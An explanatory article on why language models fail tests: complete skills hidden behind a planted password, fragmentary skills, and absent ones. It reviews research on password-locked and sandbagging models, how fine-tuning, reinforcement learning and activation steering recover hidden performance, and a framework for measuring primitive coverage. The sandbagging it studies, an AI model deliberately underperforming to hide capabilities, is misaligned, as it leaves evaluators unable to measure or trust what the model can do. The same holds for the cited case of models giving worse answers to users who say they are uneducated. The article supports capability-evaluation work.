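# Incomplete and fragmentary latent capabilities that no unlocking step can recover

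## Showing a capability, having it, and having only its parts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its capabilities are the tasks it can do well, such as translating French or finding a fault in a program. Nobody can read these directly from the network, so developers infer them from tests. A model that fails a test may have the whole skill but not show it, lack something the skill requires, or have parts of the skill without a working whole. In the last case, it might do each step correctly when told which step to do but be unable to put the steps together, or it might be able to finish the job only with a tool it hasn't been given. A skill that exists only in such parts is a fragmentary capability.

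Why a model fails affects what a small intervention can achieve. If a skill is complete but unshown, a password, a better prompt or a few worked examples may bring it out. Such interventions are called unlocking steps. It is much less clear what they can do for a skill that exists only in pieces. When one seems to work, it is also unclear whether it uncovered the skill or built it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) write in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching the model a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Before any training, the two cases can look exactly alike, because tests measure only the behaviour a model shows.

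### Ways of getting more out of a model

Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to improve its predictions. This pre-training produces a base model. Most of the methods relevant here are applied afterwards, and only some of them change the weights.

Prompting changes only the text that the model receives, for example by adding a clearer instruction, a role to play or a few solved examples. The reply depends on both what training left in the weights and what the prompt contains, so a prompt can supply part of a skill as well as request it.

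Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on inputs that developers have paired with the outputs they want. The same fine-tuning code can be used for elicitation or teaching. Elicitation, in the strict sense, is any procedure meant to make a model show a capability it already has, and teaching is training that gives it a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large corpus of radiological images. A corpus of that size could well teach the model something new. Four solved programming problems could hardly teach a model to program, so if its code improves sharply after training on four, the likelier explanation is that it could already program.

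In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In the outcome-based version, the model gets a reward only when the final result, or the whole solution, is correct. Developers use this version mostly where a program can check correctness, as in mathematics and code. It needs no demonstrations, but the model must sometimes succeed, because otherwise the algorithm has nothing to reward.

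A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes each new one, which can turn a hard problem into a series of easier ones. Users can request this in a prompt, and developers now also train models to do it by default.

Scaffolding is software around the model. It passes the model's output to a tool, such as a command line, a web browser or a store of notes, returns the result to the model, and repeats. The weights stay the same, but the system can do more than the model alone.

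People who test models for dangerous capabilities use all of these. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests in areas that include cyber attacks and criminal misuse. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting a model to break a task down, giving it access to a Python interpreter or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, using agent scaffolds, and having model instances criticise one another. Testing with a bare question gives too low an estimate of what a skilled user could achieve, possibly by a lot. AISI cites research that equates the gains from such techniques with those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Developers have committed to similar methods. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolding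 and tools during evaluations, with effort scaled to the resources of the people who might misuse the model.

For an evaluator who wants to know the worst that a model could help someone do, it hardly matters whether a technique revealed a skill or added one. AISI accordingly describes elicitation as either unlocking or enhancing latent abilities. The difference matters more to anyone who has to predict what a slightly larger effort would achieve or interpret an evaluation in which every technique failed.

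### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. Similarly, a base model may be unable to answer in the required format, yet the probabilities it assigns to possible completions may show the competence the test was meant to measure.

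Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer similar definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, though they call them informal and say they know of no rigorous account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes any prompt that itself effectively provides the capability. The capability is *hidden* from a particular party if such a prompt exists but that party does not know it, so a capability may be hidden from an auditor but not from the developer.

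They illustrate a reasonable prompt with the task of translating single French words into English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, because it gives the model no information about French. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the model could look up every answer, and success would show only that it can use a dictionary.

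The gap between exhibiting and possessing a capability also appears outside laboratory constructions. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and others, who found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could give better answers but did not give them to everyone. It is much harder to support the claim that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt that nobody has tried might still elicit it.

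The definition also deliberately covers only what someone could exploit by sending prompts to a model over the internet. It excludes what fine-tuning could easily bring out, although anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune. A model that would do a task after fine-tuning on four examples may thus count as lacking the capability, as would a model that needs a large new training run. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise set aside gains from tools, scaffolds and training long enough to teach something new. This suits their purpose of testing whether fine-tuning recovers skills that a prompt could also reach, but it leaves most fragmentary capabilities undescribed.

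A stricter definition of capability leaves the same gap. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who transfer reasoning behaviour from one model to another, count a capability as present only if average performance over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. They then distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (directly adjusting the network's internal activity) can elicit, from absent ones, which require explicit training. This puts a model that can do every step of a task but needs training to combine them in the same class as a model that can do none of the steps, although the first has far less left to learn.

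### Three models that all score zero

A small artificial task makes the differences easier to see. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds 3 to the first digit modulo 10, dropping any ten, so 8 becomes 1. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. The order matters, because G followed by F would give 82137. F and G are primitives, the single operations that a larger task requires, and doing F and then G is a composition of them.

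Any current chatbot could follow these rules if a prompt spelled them out. Suppose prompts name the operations only by their letters, so a model must have learned in training what each letter stands for. A prompt that states the rule for G would then serve as the dictionary.

Models usually answer with some randomness, so a single attempt is a poor guide to what they can do. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, and the answers are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

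pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem on 1 per cent of tries (p = 0.01), its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 per cent. The formula applies to one problem at a time, so for a whole test researchers average the results over the problems. Lucky guesses matter little in the digit task, because a random five-digit string is right once in 100,000 tries. But a score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each try would fail all 64 about 94 per cent of the time.

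Now take three models, each of which fails every one of its 64 attempts at F-then-G under ordinary prompts.

One of them has a locked capability. It performs the composition correctly whenever the prompt contains a certain password, and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained real models like this, on coding and mathematics among other tasks, to find out which methods would recover the skill without the password. By their definitions, the model has the capability, but it is hidden from anyone without the password.

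Another model has a fragmentary capability. It answers 82134 when asked for F on 48213, and 12134 when asked for G on 82134. When asked for F and then G, it might stop after the rotation, apply G to the original string, or produce something with no evident connection to either rule. It has never done the two together, and no password would make it do so.

The remaining model lacks the capability. It can do F but has not learned G. Its skill could also be called fragmentary, since F is a piece of the larger skill. But the cases are worth distinguishing because no amount of help with combining operations would get this model to 12134 until it had learned G.

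| Request | Locked | Fragmentary | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F then G on 48213, no password | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| F then G on 48213, with password | 12134 | wrong | wrong |
| F alone on 48213 | depends on the lock | 82134 | 82134 |
| G alone on 82134 | depends on the lock | 12134 | wrong |

An evaluator who ran only the test in the top row would record zero for all three models. The tests in the other rows distinguish the models, but to run them the evaluator must already know the password and which primitives make up the task. For a natural skill that ordinary training happened to leave unshown, there may be no password to find and no agreed list of parts.

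The fragmentary model also makes it harder to say what counts as a reasonable prompt. An instruction to write down the intermediate string before answering seems fair, since it adds nothing about the digits. If that were enough, the model would have the capability after all. A prompt that supplies 82134 and asks only for G gives the model the result of F, which is half of the task. A scaffold that asks for F, copies the answer, and then asks for G falls between these two cases. Its second prompt contains 82134, but the model produced that string, and the software only copied it from one step to the next. The informal definition does not settle whether the model can then do F-then-G, or only the model together with its scaffold.

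### What can be missing when the parts are there

Fragmentary capabilities come in at least three kinds. In the simplest, the model can perform every primitive but has no working way to string them together, as with the digit model above. In the second, the model has learned to combine the operations, but never in a particular order or at a particular length, so it might handle F-then-G reliably and fail on G-then-F-then-G. In the third, the model lacks a tool. If asked to alternate F and G ten thousand times, it may write a correct short program and still have no answer, because it has no way to run the program.

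The line between unassembled pieces and unpractised combinations is blurred. A model that has only ever done F and G separately has unassembled pieces because it never practised the combination, and the same training examples might fix both conditions. It is more useful to separate cases by where the joining has to happen. With the digit strings, a model can write down 82134 and work from there. Questions that link two facts may not allow a written intermediate step. For example, a model may be able to state that Angkor Wat is in Cambodia and that Cambodia's currency is the riel, but be asked for the currency used at Angkor Wat and allowed to write only the answer. It then has to retrieve "Cambodia" and use it inside the network, in a single pass. A model that joins skills well in writing may be poor at joining facts this way, and practice at one may not help with the other.

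## Locked capabilities and why a few examples recover them

To test whether a method can recover a hidden skill, researchers need a model that certainly has one. They know of only a few natural cases, and in those it is hard to tell how much skill there was to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore planted a skill themselves and hid it behind a password. With the password, they could measure the model's skill and compare it with what each method recovered without the password.

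### How to lock a skill inside a model

A password-locked model learns to imitate two policies, or ways of answering the same kind of problem, one strong and the other weak. Greenblatt and colleagues built two collections of training examples. One pairs each bare problem with the weak policy's answer. The other puts a password before and after each problem and pairs it with the strong policy's answer. They then fine-tuned a single model on both. If x is a problem,

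training data = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}.

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a string of chess moves or a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn to respond to the correct password rather than to any odd addition.

For most tasks, the weak policy came from Pythia-1B, a small language model. The researchers first trained it to imitate the strong policy, after which it attempted each problem in the proper form but usually failed. Without the password, a locked model therefore attempts problems rather than refusing or writing nonsense, and an evaluator might easily mistake it for a much less capable model.

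They did this for four tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model that received the lock | Source of the weak policy | Demonstrations used for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B, coding version | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (the MATH dataset) | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B, mathematics version | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a faulty program | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B, coding version | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
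| Multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The answer key |

The problems for locking, unlocking and final scoring were all different, so a model could not do well by remembering answers from an earlier stage.

### What it took to open the lock in 2024

On the three tasks that require long written answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four. Even with a single demonstration, the weights were updated many times, because the researchers trained on it hundreds of times. They chose the number of repetitions that gave the best test results.

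Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because each answer is only a choice among a few options. A worked program gives the model a lot of information about the kind of response its trainers want, but a letter gives it very little and is easy to memorise. The skill was as complete in the MMLU model as in the others, so needing hundreds of examples does not prove that a model had only pieces of a skill.

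The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, ended up better than Llama-7B but worse than they were with the password, and adding more of these answers did not close the gap. In the program-explanation task, even good reference explanations left a gap, which closed when the demonstrations came from the strong policy itself. This suggests that the reference explanations were hard for the model to imitate.

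As a check, training locked models on a few more of the weak policy's answers unexpectedly raised correctness slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were mostly wrong, so they are unlikely to have taught the model how to solve the problems. More likely, almost any further training would have disturbed the lock a little. The effect was much too small to account for the main results.

Unlocking also spread beyond the material used for training. After fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics, the models recovered their performance on the others. Training on one group of MMLU subjects usually helped with the rest, though how much depended on the group. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped unlock the other. This happened even when each area had its own password, although those locks were less secure to begin with. The researchers think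 it was easier for the models to learn to give correct answers in general than to give them only in one subject, such as biology.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for cases where an evaluator has no good demonstrations but can still recognise a correct answer. In one, expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts, repeating the process 50 times. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided that the weak policy was good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where Pythia-1B almost never found a solution to imitate. When the weak policy produced random text, reinforcement learning could not recover the skill at all.

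A locked model's initial success rate matters so much because reinforcement learning needs correct answers to reward. If the model gets one problem in a hundred right, a round of 640 attempts contains about six correct answers, and the next round starts from a slightly better model. If it is right once in 100,000 tries, like a random guess at a five-digit string, there is roughly a 73 per cent chance that none of the 32,000 attempts across all 50 rounds will be correct. The hidden skill could be equally good in both cases. Fine-tuning first on a few solutions from a mediocre model often helped, because the locked model then got some answers right that reinforcement learning could reward.

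### A lock that was there from the start

In all these experiments the lock came after pre-training, so it might have been unusually shallow and easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with a toy task and networks of only 18 million parameters (adjustable weights), small enough for them to train from scratch.

The task has 32 functions, each of which turns four digits into four others. A prompt names the functions to apply and gives the starting digits, such as function 3 and then function 5 on 1618. The model has to write 0907, the result of function 3, and then 0079, the result of applying function 5 to 0907. The strong policy does this correctly. The weak policy treats 16 of the 32 functions as if they left the digits unchanged.

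Some of the networks learned the task properly first and acquired the lock through later fine-tuning. Others were trained on both kinds of example from the beginning, so they never went through a period of performing well without the password. This second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but the amount was still small and they all unlocked eventually. The difference is therefore not large enough to undermine the results from the larger models.

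The toy model in this experiment also hid a whole skill. The experiment resembles a test of fragmentary skills because it involves applying operations in order, as in the F-then-G task. However, the network had learned to imitate a strong policy that had practised composing functions, so with the password it could carry out the whole sequence. Even without the password it practised working through a sequence, though half of the functions did nothing. To produce a fragment, the researchers would have had to train the network on one function at a time and never show it a correct sequence of two, with or without the password.

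### Later tests with harder locks and other methods

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and others compared a wider range of methods and built a tougher lock using circuit-breaking, which trains the network's internal activity, as well as its output, to be different when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden performance, but steering the internal activity could not. On programming tasks, prompting was much less useful, and fine-tuning was the dependable method. They recommended that evaluators fine-tune where they can.

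The negative result on steering did not last. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used a different kind of steering on eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded the internal activity of each model with and without the password and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction, v, in the space of possible activity. The position of any activity h along v is a single number, and Le and colleagues replaced it with t, the average value when the password is present:

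h → h − (h · v)v + t v.

They did this at five layers of the network, without changing the weights. It recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. A random direction recovered almost nothing. In the two models they tested with smaller samples, two pairs of recordings were enough to find a direction that recovered 97 per cent.

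Their measurements may also explain the earlier failure. In one model, they moved the number gradually from its locked value to its unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose sharply about 61 per cent of the way along, and then levelled off. Ordinary steering, which adds a fixed push to the activity, may not reach this threshold.

The result is useful here because t is the same for every question and contains nothing about chemistry or which option is right, so the model must work out the answer with machinery it already has. A direction found with school science questions even recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, which fits the spread across subjects that Greenblatt and colleagues saw. In programming, however, the method worked well on three models made for code but recovered only 39 per cent of the gap in a general one. It also failed on the circuit-broken lock, and a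 direction taken from a model prompted to answer badly did not open a lock created by fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning has had a more mixed record than the 2024 results suggest. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that one correct demonstration of a task fully recovered the hidden performance on it in much larger locked models, of 70 billion parameters. But the same treatment sometimes improved models that had no lock. A jump in performance after one example is therefore weak evidence that someone hid the skill, because the model may only have been performing below its ability before.

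Taylor and colleagues also found that unlocking spread widely from one task to others in a model with a lock on many tasks, but hardly at all in a model with a lock on only one. This makes sense if fine-tuning mainly corrects whatever goes wrong on its own examples, because a model that already performs normally on the training task has no lock there to correct. An evaluator who can make demonstrations only for harmless tasks therefore can't rely on them to reveal a skill that is locked elsewhere.

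Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, report weaker results from fine-tuning the multiple-choice models from *The Elicitation Game*. In one of the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers averaged 28 per cent accuracy over five runs, with a spread of about 17 points either way. Putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 58 per cent. In a separate test, they fine-tuned models prompted to underperform, using four examples for each. The results again varied widely between runs, but varied less with more examples.

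These figures are consistent with the finding that one demonstration can be enough, because that finding concerned long answers. Multiple choice already required more demonstrations in 2024. But the figures show that fine-tuning on a handful of examples can fail even when the model has the complete skill and a prompt can elicit it.

### Why so little training can be enough

An appendix to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* contains a general argument for expecting fine-tuning to work quickly. It concerns a model that performs worse in a test than in real use, but it applies just as well to a prompt without a password and a prompt with one. It has three premises:

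1. In some situation, the model already does the whole task well.
2. Little information separates that situation from the one in which the model does badly.
3. When the separating information is small, fine-tuning needs only a few examples to find a change in the weights that makes the model behave in the bad situation as it does in the good one.

If all three are true, a few examples should be enough to recover the skill. The change might work by making the network's activity resemble what the missing cue would have produced. The examples would only have to indicate which of two existing behaviours the trainers want, rather than explain how to do the task.

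A planted lock fits this description closely. Premise 1 is true because the researchers trained the model to perform well with the password. Premise 2 is true because the two prompts differ by one sentence, and the model only has to detect whether that sentence is present. Donoway and colleagues measure this kind of information in bits. Premise 3 is the uncertain one, and Redwood Research presents it only as a plausible guess about what training does, but the experiments give it considerable support for planted locks. Le and colleagues could open most of their locks by changing one number at each of five layers, which suggests that there are small changes for fine-tuning to find. The MMLU results show that even a small change can take hundreds of examples when each example conveys very little.

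For a fragmentary skill, premise 1 is false. The fragmentary model from the digit task does not do F and then G in any situation, so it has no complete behaviour to switch to. Premise 2 then doesn't apply, because it is about how much the bad situation differs from a good one, and there is no good one. The method Le and colleagues used would have the same problem at its first step, which needs recordings of the model doing the task properly.

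Suppose a trainer shows both the locked and the fragmentary model one worked example: 48213, then 82134, then 12134. For the locked model, the example is a hint about which policy to follow, and it can already follow that policy on every other string. The fragmentary model has to learn from the example that the output of one operation should become the input of the next, and then apply this to strings, and perhaps operations, that the example does not contain.

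Recovery should take little training under the conditions the argument gives, but it may also take little when one of them fails. A model that can do both operations perfectly may need very little training to join them, especially if it can write down the intermediate string. But experiments on password-locked models are not evidence for this, because all of those models had the joined skill before the unlocking began.

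### How planted locks differ from natural ones

A skill that a model doesn't show after ordinary training may be harder to recover than a planted one, even if it is complete. Greenblatt and colleagues describe three ways the results from their models could be misleading on this point.

The mechanism may be different in a natural model. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, answering well if the password is there and badly otherwise. A natural model's failure to show a skill might depend on context in much more complicated ways. It would then take more information to separate its good behaviour from its bad, and premise 2 would be less secure. Le and colleagues likewise leave open whether natural cases have a threshold that a fixed change could cross.

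Reinforcement learning may also have fewer successful attempts to reinforce in a natural model, which might never try the approach that would show its skill. The weak policy in these experiments came from a model trained to imitate the strong one, so its attempts were of the right kind and some succeeded.

The last difference is salience, the researchers' term for how readily the good behaviour emerges. Their locked models had seen many explicit examples of good answers to exactly the kind of problem in the test, so good answers may have been relatively easy to elicit even without the password. A natural model might have learned the skill from scattered text that never presented it as the way to respond. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that fine-tuning could then need many more examples, and they consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate hiding.

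Roger and Greenblatt, writing about the work afterwards, see it as good reason to think that elicitation is fairly easy when the good output is salient to the model. They also say that password-locked models are "not an amazing model" of accidental failures. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that their own locked models may be easier to unlock than a real model that hides what it can do. The evidence for easy recovery is therefore strong for complete skills behind simple, planted locks, but weaker for complete skills hidden without a planted lock.

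Greenblatt and colleagues also note that tools and further fine-tuning can expand the capabilities of a model or of a system built around it. Unlocking a password-locked model does not expand its capabilities in either of these ways, so the number of examples needed does not indicate how much work a new tool or longer training in combining steps would require, or what either would achieve.

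## Pieces without the whole: how the state is defined and measured

Since no password brings out a fragmentary skill, evaluators have to detect it indirectly. They can score the parts of a task and the whole task separately and look for models that do well on the parts but badly on the whole.

Qu developed this idea into a measurement procedure, prompted by a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can already do, and that developers should measure this before training starts.

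### Scoring the whole and the parts

Full-solution support is how often a model already produces a complete correct solution without help. For a single problem, Qu estimates it as pass@K, where K is the largest number of samples the evaluator can feasibly draw. Qu calls this "effective" support because sampling can't distinguish a solution the model would never write from one it writes once in ten million tries. The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. It will be too high if answers are easy to guess, so Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a random selection of the successes.

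Primitive coverage is how reliably the model performs each operation that a correct solution requires. The evaluator takes a correct solution from a person, a stronger model or a program and splits it into operations. For each one, a prompt names the operation and supplies the correct input, so the model doesn't have to decide what to do next. If q₁ to qₘ are the success rates on these prompts, the coverage of problem x is

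c(x) = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ).

For F-then-G on 48213, the evaluator would ask for F on 48213 and, separately, G on 82134. A model that gets the rotation right 98 per cent of the time and the addition right 60 per cent of the time has 60 per cent coverage. Qu uses the minimum because one unreliable operation can spoil the whole solution, and an average of 79 per cent would hide that weakness.

But the minimum can make a long task look easier than it is. If a model does each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it will finish a two-step task about 90 per cent of the time and a fifty-step task only 8 per cent of the time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to a puzzle that takes 1,023 steps. A model that makes one error per thousand steps would complete it only about 36 per cent of the time. Such a model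 may have no trouble joining steps and may fail only because slips accumulate. For long tasks, it is therefore better to compare success on the whole with the product q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ than with the smallest q. A skill looks fragmentary if the model's success rate on the whole task is much lower than the product.

### Three regimes and a warning sign

Qu divides the possible combinations of scores into three training regimes and one case that calls for further investigation:

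| Full-solution support | Primitive coverage | Qu's term | What Qu recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Amplification | Reinforcement learning that rewards correct results |
| Low | High | Composition-limited | Examples of combined operations, easier problems first, scaffolding or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | Training on the missing operations, before or alongside reinforcement learning |
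| High | Low | Diagnostic mismatch | Checking the measurements |

A model that can do F and G separately but not F and then G is composition-limited. Reinforcement learning alone may still help such a model if it sometimes completes the sequence by chance. A model that has never learned G is acquisition-limited.

A diagnostic mismatch occurs when a model solves whole problems but fails separate prompts testing the operations those problems supposedly require. Qu advises reading the model's successful solutions. If they use different operations, the evaluator's list of required operations was wrong. If they use the listed operations, the separate prompts were bad tests. If the reasoning doesn't support the answers, the model may have memorised them or found a shortcut, and its success probably won't carry over to new problems.

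The boundaries between regimes depend on the threshold evaluators choose for each score, and Qu gives no principled way to choose it. A solution that appears once in five samples and one that appears once in 100,000 could both count as amplification, but the rarer one would be far harder to train on.

The scheme also has no separate category for a locked capability. If the lock does not affect F and G, a model tested without the password will look composition-limited, and if the lock covers them as well, it will look acquisition-limited. An evaluator can therefore infer from low scores that a skill is fragmentary or absent only with some reason to think that no better prompt exists. Qu makes a similar point about coverage, noting that a low score may come from a poorly chosen test rather than a missing skill.

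### Giving the model a head start

Qu also proposes a more direct test of whether a model has trouble joining steps. The evaluator takes a correct solution, gives the model the first t steps and measures how often it completes the rest. If H(t) is that success rate, then H(0) is the success rate without help, and the handoff gap is

gap at t = H(t) − H(0).

Qu calls the plot of H(t) against t a handoff curve. If the task is to apply F, then G, then F again, starting from 48213, the correct strings after the three steps are 82134, 12134 and 21341. H(0) is the success rate on the full sequence. For H(1), the model receives 82134 and has two operations left. For H(2), it also receives 12134 and only has to rotate once more. A model that performs each operation perfectly but can't combine them would have an H(0) close to 0 and an H(2) close to 1, so its gap would be almost 1.

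A gap can also appear when the model has no trouble joining operations, because a head start leaves it fewer steps in which to make a mistake. If it gets each operation right 90 per cent of the time and combines them without difficulty, H(0) is about 73 per cent and H(2) is 90 per cent, a gap of 17 points.

The supplied steps may also reveal more than their results, since they show how to set out a solution and perhaps what comes next. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, took care to avoid this. They used a number game called Countdown, in which the task might be to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. Two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. They supplied only the opening number and operator, here "4 ×", and checked that this did not help to predict which of the possible solutions would follow, although longer extracts from a solution did.

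In a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, this small hint raised the rate of completing a solution from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent on openings the model rarely chose for itself. The model could do the remaining arithmetic a fair amount of the time but seldom started that way. This is closer to a locked skill than a fragmentary one, but it also produces a handoff gap.

In the digit task, the prompt lists the operations in order, so the model never has to find a plan. A mathematical proof requires one. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) divides a model's written reasoning into blocks and separates finding a strategy from carrying it out:

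P(solved within K blocks) = Σ p(k) · ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

Here p(k) is the probability that the model first finds a workable strategy in block k, and ε(n) is the probability that it finishes within n blocks once it has a strategy, counting the block in which it found the strategy. The researchers estimate ε by giving the model a strategy and measuring how often it completes the proof. This assumes that a model can follow someone else's strategy about as well as its own. A handoff test relies on the same assumption, which may fail if the supplied steps are unlike anything the model would write.

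Qu suggests comparing different kinds of help. An evaluator could tell the model only the next operation or only the current string. If the operation is enough, the model probably has trouble choosing what to do. If it needs the string, it is probably losing track of its intermediate results.

### The arithmetic of rare solutions

Full-solution support matters so much to Qu because of how reinforcement learning works. Qu used a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the calculation. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its weight in the update is

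Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Correct answers get positive weights and wrong ones negative weights. But if every answer is wrong, every rᵢ equals r̄, every weight is zero, and the rewards from that problem don't change the model at all. The same happens if every answer is correct.

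Only a mixed group is therefore of any use. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of G answers is mixed is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

When p is very small, this is roughly G × p. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in a thousand, fewer than one group in a hundred would be mixed.

Now suppose that a complete solution has a probability of one in a million. Sampling 64 answers to each of 2,000 problems gives 128,000 attempts, with an expected number of successes of

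128,000 × 0.000001 = 0.128.

The chance of even one success is about 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of cases there is nothing to reward, even if the model performs every individual operation perfectly.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task. The team's remedies were an easier task, a gradual increase in difficulty and a check before training that groups contained both successes and failures. More elaborate algorithms don't necessarily help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four methods all stayed at zero on a task that the base model never solved, including two that tried to judge intermediate steps by sampling continuations from them and were trained for about five times as long. The algorithms learned the task when the base model started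 with a success rate of about 20 per cent.

A score of zero on a test doesn't prove that p is too small for training, though. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent attempts at a problem all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2 per cent. If 64 attempts all fail, the same formula gives a limit of about 4.6 per cent.

### Qu's experiment with F and G

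Qu tested the framework on three small models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B. Each problem applied a sequence of two to four operations, including both F and G, to a five-digit string. A program checked every intermediate string as well as the final one, so the model could not earn a reward for a lucky final answer.

Qu used supervised training to produce several versions of each model. M1 learned only F. M2 learned F and G separately, with no problems that mixed them. Qu then trained further copies of M1 and M2 on either 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences, in a single pass. The copies of M1 were therefore trained on G only as part of a longer sequence.

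Before reinforcement learning, Qu measured each version on 150 problems that it had not seen, with 64 samples per problem. Every version then received the same treatment, 150 GRPO updates, which Qu repeated with three random seeds. M1 never solved a problem before or after this, and neither did M1 with 100 mixed examples. The results for the other versions were as follows, with the scores after training averaged over the three seeds:

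| Model | Training history | G alone | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | M1 + 300 mixed examples | 0% | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | M2 | 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | M2 + 100 mixed examples | 100% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | M2 + 300 mixed examples | 100% | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | M1 + 300 mixed examples | 0% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 2.0% → 24.2% |
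| Gemma-3-1B | M2 | 100% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | M2 + 100 mixed examples | 100% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | M2 + 300 mixed examples | 100% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | M1 + 300 mixed examples | 1% | 0.5% → 39.9% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | M2 | 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | M2 + 100 mixed examples | 100% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
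| Qwen2.5-1.5B | M2 + 300 mixed examples | 100% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

The M2 models are the clearest examples of a fragmentary capability. They performed F and G almost perfectly, yet none of their 28,800 attempts at mixed problems (9,600 per model) was correct. Accumulated errors can't explain this, because the product of two success rates near 1 is also near 1. Reinforcement learning then did not improve the two Qwen models.

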